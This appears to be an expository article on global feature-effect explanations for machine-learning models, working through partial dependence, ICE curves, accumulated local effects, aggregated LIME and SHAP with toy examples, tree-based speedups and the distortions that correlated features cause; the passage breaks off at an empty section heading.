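# From local explanations to global feature effects: partial dependence, accumulated local effects and aggregated LIME

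## What does it mean to build a global explanation from local ones?

A trained machine-learning model is a function, written f, that takes a list of inputs, called features, and returns a prediction. For example, it might take the surface area, number of rooms and district of an apartment and return a price. In a linear regression, each feature's coefficient gives its effect. A random forest (an average over many decision trees) or a neural network has no such coefficients, so analysts often treat f as a black box, changing the inputs and recording what happens to the output. Methods that need only such queries are called "model-agnostic" because they work for any f.

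A local explanation describes the model at or near one data point, for instance how the predicted price of one apartment would change if only its surface changed. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, though authors differ on what this covers. *Regional Explanations* (2026) refers to the model's behaviour across the entire input space, whereas Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, refer to its average behaviour for a given dataset. The narrower wording fits most of the methods in use, which merge local explanations from a finite set of data points. *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) developed this approach into a set of tools that combine many explanations of single predictions to describe the model's structure.

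People want a global explanation when they care about how a model behaves overall rather than a single prediction, as in scientific inference, auditing or debugging. Researchers in medicine, engineering, microbiology and climate science already publish global feature effect curves as findings.

### Effect and importance

A global explanation describes either a feature's effect or its importance. The effect is how the prediction changes as the feature's value changes, usually shown as a curve. The importance is a single number for how much the feature matters to the model, and it doesn't show the direction or shape of the effect.

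*Effector*, by Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024), gives both a feature's effect and its importance in a bike-rental example. A neural network predicts hourly rentals in a city bike scheme from the time and the weather. The effect of the hour of day is a curve with two commuting peaks on working days and a single leisure peak on other days. The importance of the hour is 122 rentals, the highest of any feature, calculated as the spread of the average curve around its own mean. An analyst can use that number to decide to look at the hour first, but can't recover the commuting peaks from it.

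You can always get a feature's importance from its effect curve by measuring how much the curve varies. *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* (Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues, 2019) describes one such measure, the standard deviation of the feature's average effect curve over the data. A flat curve scores zero. The curve can't be recovered from the score, because a line that rises by 20 and a line that falls by 20 over the same data score the same.

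A second family of importance measures is based on what a feature does for the model's accuracy rather than on its effect curve. Permutation importance, the best-known member, shuffles one feature's values among the data points and records how much the prediction error grows. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, also define importance through predictive power. Their method, SAGE, divides that power among the features while accounting for how they work together. The two families can disagree. If an overfitted model reacts strongly to a column of pure noise, the column's effect curve may swing widely and give it high importance, yet shuffling the column in fresh data leaves the error unchanged on average. Calling a feature important is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies whether it matters to the predictions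 or to their accuracy.

### The recipe in four steps

Scholbeck and colleagues noticed that model-agnostic methods with very different notation go through the same stages of work: sample some data points, intervene on their feature values, obtain predictions, aggregate. The intervention and the predictions together produce the local explanation. Treating them as one step, and giving the weights a step of their own, yields a recipe that is convenient for comparing aggregates:

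1. Choose the explained set, meaning the data points that will each get a local explanation.
2. Compute a local explanation at each of them.
3. Choose the weight that each local explanation will carry.
4. Combine them, by averaging, by summing along the axis of a feature, or by ranking.

Partial dependence (PD) averages individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, each of which traces the prediction for one data point as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed. Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up small prediction differences along a feature's range. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains one prediction by fitting a simple weighted model to the outputs of f on perturbed copies of the input. The same paper introduces SP-LIME, a procedure for choosing a handful of those explanations to show to a person.

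The fourth method needs a definition first. A SHAP value is one feature's share of one prediction: the change in the prediction when the feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from Shapley values, a rule in cooperative game theory for sharing a payout among players. If v(K) is the expected prediction when only the features in the set K are known, and there are p features in all, the share of feature j is

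$$\phi_j=\sum_{K\subseteq P\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|K|!\,(p-|K|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(K\cup\{j\})-v(K)\big],$$

where P is the set of all features. With two features the arithmetic fits on one line. Say the average predicted price is 200 (in thousands), rising to 260 once the surface is known, to 230 if only the number of rooms is known, and to 310 with both. Surface adds 60 if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 70. Rooms add 30 or 50, which gives 40. The two shares sum to 110, exactly the gap between this prediction and the average one.

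| Method | Explained set | Local explanation | Weights | Combination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | All data points, or a random sample | ICE curve | Equal | Average at each feature value | Effect curve |
| ALE | All data points, sorted into intervals of the feature | Prediction at the interval's upper edge minus prediction at its lower edge | Equal within an interval | Average within each interval, then sum along the axis and centre | Effect curve |
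| SP-LIME | All points in a given set | Absolute LIME weights, one row per point | Equal | Sum per feature and take the square root, then pick points that cover the highest-scoring features | Feature scores and a short list of explained points |
| Mean absolute SHAP | Usually all training points | SHAP values | Equal | Average the absolute values, then rank | Importance ranking |

Most entries in the weights column are "equal". When every data point has equal weight, common kinds of data point dominate the result, and a group that makes up two per cent of the data gets two per cent of the weight. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) raise this as a fairness problem, because an average can conceal harmful behaviour towards, for example, older patients.

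The last step, averaging the attributions, matters just as much. Suppose a feature's attributions (its shares of single predictions) are +10 for half of the data points and −10 for the other half. Their signed average is 0 and their absolute average is 10. The signed average correctly gives the feature's net push but doesn't show how much the model relies on the feature, while the absolute average measures that reliance but not the net push. *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (2026), which concerns faults in mobile networks, makes this choice a setting. It adds up each feature's attributions over time, either with their signs or in absolute value, and then averages over the predictions.

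Even after one settles on absolute values, the mean is only one possible summary. Suppose that, across 100 data points, one feature has an attribution of 1 at every point, while another has 0 at 95 points and 15 at the remaining five. The first feature ranks higher by mean absolute value, 1 to 0.75, but the second ranks higher by range, the largest attribution minus the smallest, 15 to 0. Okeson and colleagues recommend looking at several rankings together, including the range, since a large range marks a feature with a strong influence on at least some points. In their preliminary interviews with ten machine-learning developers, all ten used the ranking by mean absolute value somewhere in their work, though several knew that it underrates rare features with large effects. The sample was small and recruited through mailing lists and contacts, but the result fits with the ready-made availability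 of this ranking in common software packages.

### Where the other features' values come from

To vary one feature, or to treat it as unknown, a method has to fill in values for the other features. It can draw them from the marginal or the conditional distribution. The marginal distribution is the distribution of the other features across the whole dataset. The conditional distribution is their distribution among data points that share a given value of the feature being studied.

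For example, suppose a dataset has six apartments. Three have one room each and measure 20, 25 and 30 square metres, and the other three have five rooms each and measure 80, 90 and 100 square metres. If we draw the number of rooms for a 25-square-metre apartment from the marginal distribution, we get one room half the time and five rooms the other half. If we draw it from the conditional distribution, which covers only apartments of about that size, we always get one room.

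If the model predicts a price of 3 per square metre plus 20 per room, the marginal average prediction at 25 square metres is 135, the midpoint between 95 for a one-room apartment and 175 for a five-room one. The conditional average is 95. The whole difference comes from five-room apartments of 25 square metres, which do not exist in the data. The textbook chapter *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* uses a similarly absurd example, an apartment with five rooms in 20 square metres.

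Querying the model at feature combinations far from any training data is extrapolation. It does no harm in this toy model, because the formula is as sensible for impossible apartments as for real ones, but a fitted forest or network may not give sensible predictions there. Molnar and colleagues point out that these combinations were absent from training and will probably not occur in use either, so including the model's predictions for them in an average can be misleading.

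It would be too quick to conclude that the conditional distribution is the right one. Going from 25 to 90 square metres, the conditional average prediction rises from 95 to 370, a gain of 275. The extra surface accounts for only 195 of that. The other 80 is the price of four more rooms, which came along because large apartments have more of them. The marginal average rises by 195, the figure that belongs to surface alone. In symbols, with $x_s$ for the feature under study and $X_{\bar s}$ for all the others, the two averages are

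$$\mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar s}}\big[f(x_s,X_{\bar s})\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar s}\mid X_s=x_s}\big[f(x_s,X_{\bar s})\big].$$

If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional versions are the same. Otherwise, practitioners tend to use the marginal version, partly for convenience. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, note that conditional distributions are hard to estimate and that no ideal solution exists. The standard general-purpose estimator of SHAP values therefore draws from the marginal distribution.

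Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, as hour of day and working day do in the bike model. If a feature has no interactions, its ICE curves are parallel, so their average has the same shape as each curve. Interactions give the curves different shapes, and their average may not resemble any of them. Interaction is a property of the model, while correlation is a property of the data, so either can occur without the other.

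### The formal definition

Baniecki and colleagues put the whole idea in one line. Let g(x; f, ·) be a local explanation of f at the point x, in the form of a list of numbers, and let $p_X$ be the distribution of the data. A global explanation is then the expected local explanation:

$$G(p_X; f, g) := \mathbb{E}_{X\sim p_X}\big[g(X; f,\cdot)\big].$$

In practice, a finite dataset replaces $p_X$, and the expectation becomes an average over the points being explained, which Baniecki and colleagues call foreground data. The dot stands for a second distribution, which some local explanations need to fill in unknown features. The points that supply this distribution are called background data. Mean absolute SHAP uses both foreground and background data, while PD needs only foreground data because each explained point supplies its own values for the other features. Every point in either set requires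 model queries, so Baniecki and colleagues are interested in distribution compression, which selects a small subset that represents the full data well.

Of the four methods, PD and mean absolute SHAP fit the definition directly. For PD, g is the ICE curve evaluated at a grid of values, and for mean absolute SHAP it is the list of absolute SHAP values. ALE fits if the weights can vary between points. In a dataset of 1,000 points, each point in an interval with 10 points needs a weight of 100, and each point in an interval with 200 points needs a weight of 5, so that every interval contributes its own average. The definition covers only half of SP-LIME. Its feature scores are square roots of sums, which rank features in the same order as plain averages would, but it selects the points to show by optimisation, which no expectation reproduces.

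Averaging also assumes that the values being averaged are comparable. ICE curves are comparable because they are all in the units of the prediction, but LIME weights may not be. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, observe that the size of a weight depends on how many features the explanation contains and on the prediction it approximates, so a weight of 0.3 at one point may not mean the same at another.

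The definition depends mainly on the model f and the data distribution $p_X$, and changing either changes the result. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, show this with a model that predicts 1 when two features have the same sign and 0 otherwise. For any positive value of the first feature, partial dependence equals the probability that the second feature is positive. If the second feature is uniform between −1 and 1, the curve is at 0.5 for those values. If it is uniform between −1 and 3, the curve is at 0.75, although the model has not changed. A feature effect therefore describes a model together with a dataset, so two analysts who explain the same model on different data can draw different curves and both be right.

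## How does partial dependence average individual curves?

The ICE curve of one apartment joins the model's predicted prices at 20 square metres, at 30, at 40 and so on, with its number of rooms and its district unchanged. Partial dependence is the average of these curves across apartments. Friedman (2001) proposed it in *Greedy function approximation*, alongside gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced ICE curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* to show the individual curves behind the average.

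Write v for the value given to the feature under study, and $x^{(i)}_{\bar s}$ for the values that data point i has on all the other features. The ICE curve of point i is

$$\mathrm{ICE}_i(v)=f\big(v,\,x^{(i)}_{\bar s}\big).$$

Partial dependence is the marginal average of f at v. The integral below writes it out, with P for the marginal distribution of the other features, and the sum beside it, the mean of the n ICE curves, estimates it from the data:

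$$\mathrm{PD}(v)=\int f(v,x_{\bar s})\,dP(x_{\bar s}),\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{PD}}(v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(v,\,x^{(i)}_{\bar s}\big).$$

A different sample of data points would give a somewhat different curve, but the calculation is deterministic for a given model and dataset.

### Four data points, worked through

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Choose a grid of K values for the feature.
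2. Write one grid value into the feature's column in all n rows, leaving the other columns alone.
3. Query the model on the n altered rows.
4. Average the n predictions to get the height of the PD curve at that grid value, then return to step 2 for the next one.
5. If levels don't matter, centre the curve by subtracting a constant.

For the model f = x₁ × x₂ and a dataset of four points, (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4), the predictions over the grid 1, 2, 3, 4 for x₁ form a multiplication table.

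| Data point | x₁ set to 1 | x₁ set to 2 | x₁ set to 3 | x₁ set to 4 | Slope of the ICE curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| (2,2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| (3,3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| (4,4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Average (PD) | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 |

Each of the first four rows is the ICE curve for one data point, a straight line whose slope is that point's value of x₂. The last row is the PD curve. Only the four predictions on the diagonal (1, 4, 9 and 16) are for points in the data, and the other twelve are for unobserved combinations such as (4,1). Goldstein and colleagues mark each ICE curve with a dot at the point's own feature value, so readers can see which parts of the curve are away from the observed point.

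Curves can be centred in several ways. Goldstein and colleagues centre ICE curves by subtracting each curve's height at a reference value, and they find the curves easiest to read when that value is the feature's minimum or maximum. With the reference at x₁ = 1, all four curves start at 0 and rise to 3, 6, 9 and 12. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the PD curve's mean over the grid, here 6.25, which gives −3.75, −1.25, 1.25 and 3.75. *WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) instead subtracts the model's mean prediction on the actual data, here 7.5, which gives −5, −2.5, 0 and 2.5. The two means would be equal if the model were additive and the grid consisted of the observed values. They differ here by 1.25, the covariance of x₁ and x₂, because the features both interact and correlate. When centred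 curves come from two software packages, comparing the rises between grid values is safer than comparing the heights.

The choice of grid matters because the curve can miss effects that fall outside the grid or between its points. Goldstein and colleagues evaluate every curve at all n observed values of the feature. Herbinger and colleagues list options that need less computation: evenly spaced values, randomly chosen observed values, or quantiles. The *partial_dependence* function in the Python library scikit-learn defaults to 100 evenly spaced values between the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the curve leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of the data. A coarse grid can also miss a narrow effect. Wettenstein and colleagues imagine a model of television ratings with a sharp peak between 11:30 and 13:00, which a grid of 6:00, 10:00, 14:00 and 18:00 would miss.

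As one feature varies, a tree ensemble's prediction can change only at the thresholds where some tree splits on that feature, so evaluating the partial dependence curve once per threshold recovers it completely. Wettenstein and colleagues call the result a full PD plot. In a model of payment fraud, 66 thresholds gave the exact step function for the transaction amount, while 100 evenly spaced values still blurred its jumps.

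### When the average returns the right answer

Suppose the model is additive, meaning that f is a function g of the feature under study plus a function h of all the others. The ICE curves are then parallel copies of g, and

$$\mathrm{PD}(v)=g(v)+\mathbb{E}\big[h(X_{\bar s})\big].$$

PD returns g exactly, apart from a vertical shift, however strongly the features correlate. This is why the marginal average gave the correct gain of 195 for surface area in the apartment example. Friedman used the same property to argue against conditional averaging, which does not generally return g unless the features are independent.

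If f is instead the product of g and h, the shift becomes a factor:

$$\mathrm{PD}(v)=g(v)\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[h(X_{\bar s})\big].$$

In the four-point example, g(v) = v and the mean of x₂ is 2.5, so PD is 2.5v. PD has the right shape, a straight line through the origin, but its slope matches none of the four individual curves.

The constant factor can be negative or zero. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, considers the same product with two features that each have mean zero. The PD curve of x₁ is then flat at zero because the upward and downward ICE curves cancel, even though x₁ changes almost every prediction.

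Apley also questions whether recovering the factor is desirable when the features depend on each other. In the four-point data, the only observation at x₁ = 1 has an ICE slope of 1, and the only one at x₁ = 4 has a slope of 4. A summary of the slopes where the data lie would get steeper from left to right, whereas PD has the same slope throughout. Apley considers this debate largely academic because nobody should read a single-feature curve in isolation when the interaction is strong. That seems right, but the analyst still needs to know whether the interaction is strong.

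ICE curves can show whether a model has learned an interaction. The PD curve alone can't, since an additive model and one with interactions may have identical PD curves. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 points from x₁² + x₂ plus noise and fitted a smooth model that could include an interaction. The ICE curves for x₁ were nearly the same parabola at different heights, so the model had learned almost no spurious interaction.

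Friedman also suggested a numerical check. It uses the PD function of the chosen feature and the PD function of all the other features together, and measures how well f correlates with the two functions, or with their product, over the training data. A high correlation with the two as separate terms suggests an additive model, and a high correlation with the product suggests a multiplicative one. But the check barely distinguishes the two structures when the features move together. On the four-point data, the product correlates perfectly with f, as it should, but the additive version also reaches 0.98, because f takes the values 1, 4, 9 and 16 and a straight line fits those quite well.

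### Two features at once

PD extends to a pair of features. It fixes both at chosen values, averages the predictions over the observed values of the remaining features, and repeats this for every pair of grid values. The result is a surface, usually drawn as a heat map or contour plot. The four-point example has no other features to average over, so the two-feature PD is f itself and shows the product that the single-feature curves left out.

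Friedman gives a real example of much the same pattern. He modelled the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from their other chemical concentrations and their tectonic setting. When either gallium or zirconium was at its lowest concentration, the prediction hardly depended on the other. As either concentration rose, the effect of the other grew. Scikit-learn's guide *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* has a milder example from bike rentals. Above about 20 degrees Celsius, the prediction depends mainly on humidity, while on cooler days it depends on both temperature and humidity.

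A surface mixes the separate effects of the two features with their interaction. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, separate them by subtraction. With $m_0$ for the mean prediction, the interaction at the values v and w is

$$m_{12}(v,w)=\mathrm{PD}_{12}(v,w)-\mathrm{PD}_1(v)-\mathrm{PD}_2(w)+m_0.$$

At the point (4,4) of the example, the interaction is 16 − 10 − 10 + 7.5 = 3.5. Each feature's own effect is its PD value minus the mean prediction, 10 − 7.5 = 2.5. The mean prediction, the two features' own effects and the interaction add up to the prediction, 7.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 3.5 = 16. The SHAP value of x₁ at this point is 4.25, its own effect plus half of the interaction. Liu and colleagues object to both summaries because a PD curve leaves the interaction out and a SHAP value combines it with the feature's own effect.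 They recommend reporting the components separately, which is sound advice for a handful of features but impractical for a model with 397 features, which has 78,606 pairs.

### What the average costs

A PD curve requires a prediction for every data point at each grid value, so K grid values and n data points take K × n model calls. With 100 grid values and 10,000 data points, one feature takes a million calls. A pair of features on the same grid takes K² × n calls, or 100 million. Friedman noted that this could be slow on large datasets and that subsampling would help somewhat.

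For decision trees, he proposed a shortcut that needs only the tree. It starts at the top with a weight of 1. At a split on the feature under study, it follows the branch that matches the grid value. At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and multiplies the weight of each by the fraction of training points that took it. The PD estimate is the weighted average of the values of the leaves it reaches.

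The shortcut is very fast but not always correct. Suppose a tree for the four-point data splits first on x₁ and predicts 0 when x₁ is below 2.5. Above 2.5 it splits on x₂, predicting 10 when x₂ is below 3.5 and 20 otherwise. Setting x₁ to 4 in all four rows gives 10, 10, 10 and 20, an average of 12.5. The shortcut gives 15, because only (3,3) and (4,4) reached the split on x₂, and they went to different branches. For a tree that computes the same function but splits on x₂ first, the shortcut gives the correct average, 12.5.

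Liu and colleagues prove that this is a general defect when features are correlated. A common fast version of SHAP for trees uses the same approximation. They show that it can give different explanations for two trees with identical predictions, and that more data does not always remove the error. They also fitted boosted trees to benchmark datasets and calculated importance scores from the PD components. In 33 of 96 datasets, the scores for leading components differed by more than 30 per cent between the approximation and their exact method.

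Scikit-learn uses the shortcut by default for the tree models that support it. ICE curves require the full calculation, so adding them to a plot can move the average line. With classifiers, the shortcut also averages the model's raw scores instead of its predicted probabilities, which changes the units of the curve.

Exact calculation can still be fast. Liu and colleagues' FastPD algorithm goes through the data once and stores, for each leaf, the share of rows whose other features satisfy the leaf's conditions. In the tree above, three quarters of the rows have x₂ below 3.5, so the height at x₁ = 4 is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 12.5. FastPD reuses the stored shares for further grid values, so the work grows with n + K instead of n × K. On 8,000 points with seven features, it computed the PD functions of all feature subsets in 1.26 seconds, while direct substitution took 13,722 seconds.

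Woodelf++, the algorithm of Wettenstein and colleagues, is faster again. It uses the fact that PD is the quantity v(K) from the SHAP formula when only one feature is known. The algorithm rewrites each tree as a weighted sum of yes-or-no conditions, in which every feature takes either the grid value or a value from the data, and then evaluates that sum for all features together. For p features and T trees of depth D with L leaves each, scikit-learn's exact method takes time of order K·p·n·T·D. The order for Woodelf++ is

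$$nTL+KTLD+TL\,2^{D}D,$$

where K no longer multiplies n. Wettenstein and colleagues timed the methods on a payment-fraud dataset with 472,432 rows and 397 features and on a network-intrusion dataset with 4,898,431 rows and 127 features. Both models had 100 trees of depth at most 6. The times below are for all features together, without a graphics processor for Woodelf++.

| Task | scikit-learn | FastPD | Woodelf++ |
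|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, exact PD, 5 grid values | 58.5 min | 99 s | 14.5 s |
| Fraud, exact PD, 100 grid values | 19 hours (estimate) | 99 s | 14.8 s |
| Fraud, exact PD at every split threshold | 59.3 min | 98 s | 11.8 s |
| Fraud, exact PD for all pairs, 5 grid values | 35 days (estimate) | 130 s | 19 s |
| Fraud, approximate PD, 5 grid values | 3.3 s | – | 4.6 s |
| Intrusion, exact PD, 5 grid values | 72.1 min | 520 s | 95.6 s |
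| Intrusion, exact PD, 100 grid values | 17 hours (estimate) | 519 s | 96.2 s |

The estimates are simple extrapolations. The 19 hours, for instance, is ten times the measured time for 10 grid values. Comparing the approximate and exact rows is more informative. An analyst using scikit-learn on the fraud data had to choose between a curve that took 3.3 seconds but might be wrong and a correct one that took about an hour. Now that the exact curve takes 14.5 seconds, there is little reason to accept the approximation.

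Woodelf++'s speed advantage shrinks on small data. On a diabetes dataset with 353 rows and 5 grid values, it took 0.39 seconds, while scikit-learn's exact method took 0.25. Its running time also roughly doubles with each extra level of tree depth. On the fraud data, it rose from 11 seconds at depth 6 to 142 seconds at depth 10.

None of these algorithms works directly on a neural network, because it has no leaves to count. Liu and colleagues mention training a tree model to imitate the network's predictions and explaining the tree model instead, but any mismatch between the two models then affects the curve. Without the tree model, computing the curve still takes K × n model calls per feature.

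## Why do correlated features make partial dependence unreliable?

Even an exact PD curve is only as reliable as the predictions it averages. In the four-point example, only 4 of the 16 predictions were for real observations, and this share shrinks as the data grow. With 200 points and their 200 distinct feature values as the grid, only 200 of the 40,000 predictions are.

If the features are independent, the 39,800 invented points lie among the real ones, so the model has training data close by, but correlation moves the invented points away from the data. Suppose 200 points lie along the line x₂ = x₁ between 0 and 1, with random displacements (standard deviation 0.05) in both features. More than 99 per cent of such points have x₁ and x₂ within 0.2 of each other, but in about 64 per cent of the PD pairings the two values are further apart than that. Most of the average therefore comes from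 two regions with almost no data, one with high x₁ and low x₂ and the other with the reverse.

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that includes both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy status among the patients makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) gives a less obvious example, from models that infer the make-up of an atmosphere from its spectrum. A very high reading at 4.3 micrometres occurs only in atmospheres dominated by carbon dioxide, where the readings at 4.2 and 4.4 are high too. Computing an ICE curve raises the 4.3 reading without changing the neighbouring readings. This produces a physically impossible spectrum, and the model's response to it is unstable.

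### What the model returns where there are no data

Suppose the only data are the points (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4), with responses 1, 4, 9 and 16. Many models fit these data perfectly. The table compares the product x₁ × x₂ with three others. Tree A splits only on x₁, at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Tree B splits on x₁ at 2.5, then on x₂ at 1.5 in the lower branch and 3.5 in the upper branch. The third is the polynomial 3x₁² − 5x₁x₂ + 3x₂².

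| Model | Prediction at (4,1) | PD of x₁ at 1, 2, 3, 4 | PD of x₂ at 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 4 | 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 | 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 |
| Tree A | 16 | 1, 4, 9, 16 | 7.5, 7.5, 7.5, 7.5 |
| Tree B | 9 | 3.25, 3.25, 10.75, 10.75 | 5, 6.5, 6.5, 10 |
| Polynomial | 31 | 13, 9.5, 12, 20.5 | 13, 9.5, 12, 20.5 |

The four models make identical predictions for every observation, so more data of the same kind could not distinguish the product from the polynomial. Yet the PD curve of x₂ is a straight line for one model, flat for another, a staircase for the third, and falls then rises for the fourth. Each curve is correct for its own model, which may be enough for an analyst studying that model. But an analyst who wants to know how the response depends on x₂ will mostly see the effects of the chosen learning algorithm.

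Different models extrapolate in different ways. A tree predicts the average training response in a leaf, and the leaves at the edge of the data extend into the empty space beyond. Its predictions there may be badly wrong, but they never leave the range of the training responses. A polynomial keeps curving beyond the data, so the one in the table reaches 31 although no observed response exceeds 16. Splines, which join pieces of polynomials, can also go far outside the observed range. Neural networks are harder to characterise. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 of them on data of the same kind and found that their predictions spread apart as the inputs moved away from the data. They suspect that the cause resembles that of the wild swings of high-order polynomials outside their fitting range.

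A linear regression extends the same plane into regions without data, and because it is additive, correlation doesn't distort its PD curve. Hooker and colleagues conclude that large errors occur only when features are correlated and the learner is flexible. The clinical guide *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises against PD plots whenever features are highly correlated, on the grounds that PD assumes independence. This advice is too strict for additive models but a reasonable default for forests, boosted trees and neural networks.

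Testing the model on fresh data doesn't reveal the problem. Write f* for the true function and f for a model fitted to a random training set. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, show that when the analyst computes PD on data held out from training, its systematic error at v is

$$\mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar s}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_f\big[f(v,X_{\bar s})\big]-f^*(v,X_{\bar s})\Big].$$

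This is the model's own bias at v, averaged over the marginal distribution of the other features. A test score averages the model's errors over the places where data occur. An error in a region with almost no data therefore counts fully towards the PD curve but barely affects the test score. Someone can also deliberately make a PD plot misleading by manipulating the model's behaviour outside the data.

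### Two simulations along a line

In the final version of the paper on visualising black-box models, Apley and Jingyu Zhu measured how correlation distorts PD in two simulations. Both use 200 points scattered along the line x₂ = x₁ with the displacements described above, which gives a correlation of about 0.97. The true function is x₁ + x₂². Because it is additive, PD applied to it would return a straight line for x₁ and a parabola for x₂, apart from vertical shifts. Any other shape must come from errors in the fitted model.

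In the first simulation the responses contain no noise. Apley and Zhu grew a large regression tree and pruned it to 100 leaves, which cross-validation picked out as roughly the best size. They then drew three curves for each feature:

- The PD curve of x₁ was much too high for small x₁, and the PD curve of x₂ was much too low for small x₂.
- The M plots, which average predictions only over points with similar values of the feature, were also far off. The curves for x₁ and x₂ nearly coincided, although one true effect is linear and the other quadratic.
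- The ALE curves, which add up local differences in the prediction, lay close to the true line and the true parabola.

The PD errors can be illustrated at one invented point, (0.2, 0.9), where the true value is 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. The tree has no data there, so it returns the value of a leaf fitted to data elsewhere. A leaf from the top right, near (0.9, 0.9), gives about 1.71, while one from the bottom left, near (0.2, 0.2), gives about 0.24. Apley and Zhu report that their tree overestimated in the upper-left corner and underestimated in the lower-right one. A tree that splits mainly on x₂ would make these errors, since it predicts upper-right values in the upper-left corner. The PD curve for x₂ then includes part of the effect of x₁.

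The second simulation keeps the same design but adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the responses and replaces the tree with a neural network with ten hidden nodes. Apley and Zhu repeated the procedure 50 times, each time with 200 new points and a newly trained network. The ALE curves were close to the true effects in every repetition, but many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be of much use for understanding either effect.

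In cross-validation, these networks explained between 96.5 and 97.5 per cent of the variance in the response, about as much as a perfect model could, since noise limits it to 97.2 per cent. Checking predictive accuracy before plotting would therefore not have revealed a problem.

A correlation of 0.97 is extreme, though, and the simulations come from the inventors of ALE. Their examples with real data are more mixed. They trained a network on 17,393 hours of bike rentals in Washington, with 11 features that included both the temperature and the "feeling temperature". The PD curve for feeling temperature kept rising past 40 degrees Celsius, while the ALE curve for the same network peaked at about 26 degrees and then fell. Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE curve because few people want to cycle in such heat. That is plausible, but nobody knows the true effect, so this example can't show which curve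 is right. In an earlier version of the paper, Apley found nearly identical PD and ALE plots for a boosted-tree model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests more moderate correlations, using a predictor formed by adding explanation curves together. If the features are independent, giving each curve its own fitted coefficient should not improve this predictor, so any improvement suggests that the features are dependent. Across four types of model, the gain was roughly 1 to 2 per cent at a correlation of 0.30, 4 to 18 per cent at 0.60 and 4 to 59 per cent at 0.85. The wide range at 0.85 is consistent with the damage depending on the type of model. These results don't prove that extrapolation is the cause, because the study did not compare curves computed on and off the data.

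### The marginal plot and its fault

The obvious repair is to average only over combinations that occur. A marginal plot, or M plot, does this by estimating the conditional average of f. If N(v) is the set of data points whose feature value is close to v, and |N(v)| is their number, the simplest estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{M}}(v)=\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{i\in N(v)} f\big(v,\,x^{(i)}_{\bar s}\big).$$

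Marginal plots differ from PD plots only in which points they average. Their name causes some confusion because PD is the method that uses the marginal distribution. Apley and Zhu note that some software, including the R package gbm, calls its PD plots "marginal plots".

On the four-point data with the product model, if each neighbourhood is narrow enough to hold only one point, the M plot of x₁ is 1, 4, 9, 16. It uses only predictions for observed combinations of feature values, so all four perfectly fitting models in the table above would give the same M plot. But the M plot of x₂ is also 1, 4, 9, 16, because both features increase together in the data and each curve shows their joint effect.

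Statisticians know this fault from regression as omitted-variable bias. Suppose the response is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, and x₂ rises on average by δ for each unit of x₁. A regression on x₁ alone then has the slope

$$\beta_1+\beta_2\,\delta,$$

and the M plot of a linear model has this slope too. The same bias made the conditional average overstate the effect of surface in the apartment example. In Apley and Zhu's first simulation, both M plots should follow roughly v + v², the sum of the two effects. Each would rise by about 2 between 0 and 1, twice the true effect of either feature.

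The bias is easiest to see when the model ignores a feature. Suppose the model is f = x₂ on the four points, which ignores x₁. PD for x₁ is flat at 2.5, as it should be, but the M plot for x₁ rises from 1 to 4. Someone auditing a credit model for its use of a protected characteristic could therefore find a steep M plot for a feature the model doesn't use. The curve would correctly describe how predictions differ between the groups, which may matter for other reasons, but it would not show how the model uses that feature.

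Hooker and colleagues draw ICE curves with a solid line only where the feature value is plausible given the point's other features, which in their simulation means within two standard deviations. This helps readers, although with real data someone has to estimate the plausible range. They warn that averaging only the solid parts could be strongly misleading, because the result would attribute changes caused by x₂ to x₁. In the four-point data, counting each ICE curve only within one unit of its own point gives averages of 1.5, 4, 9 and 14. This is an M plot with a wider neighbourhood, and it has the same bias.

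### Permuting and substituting features

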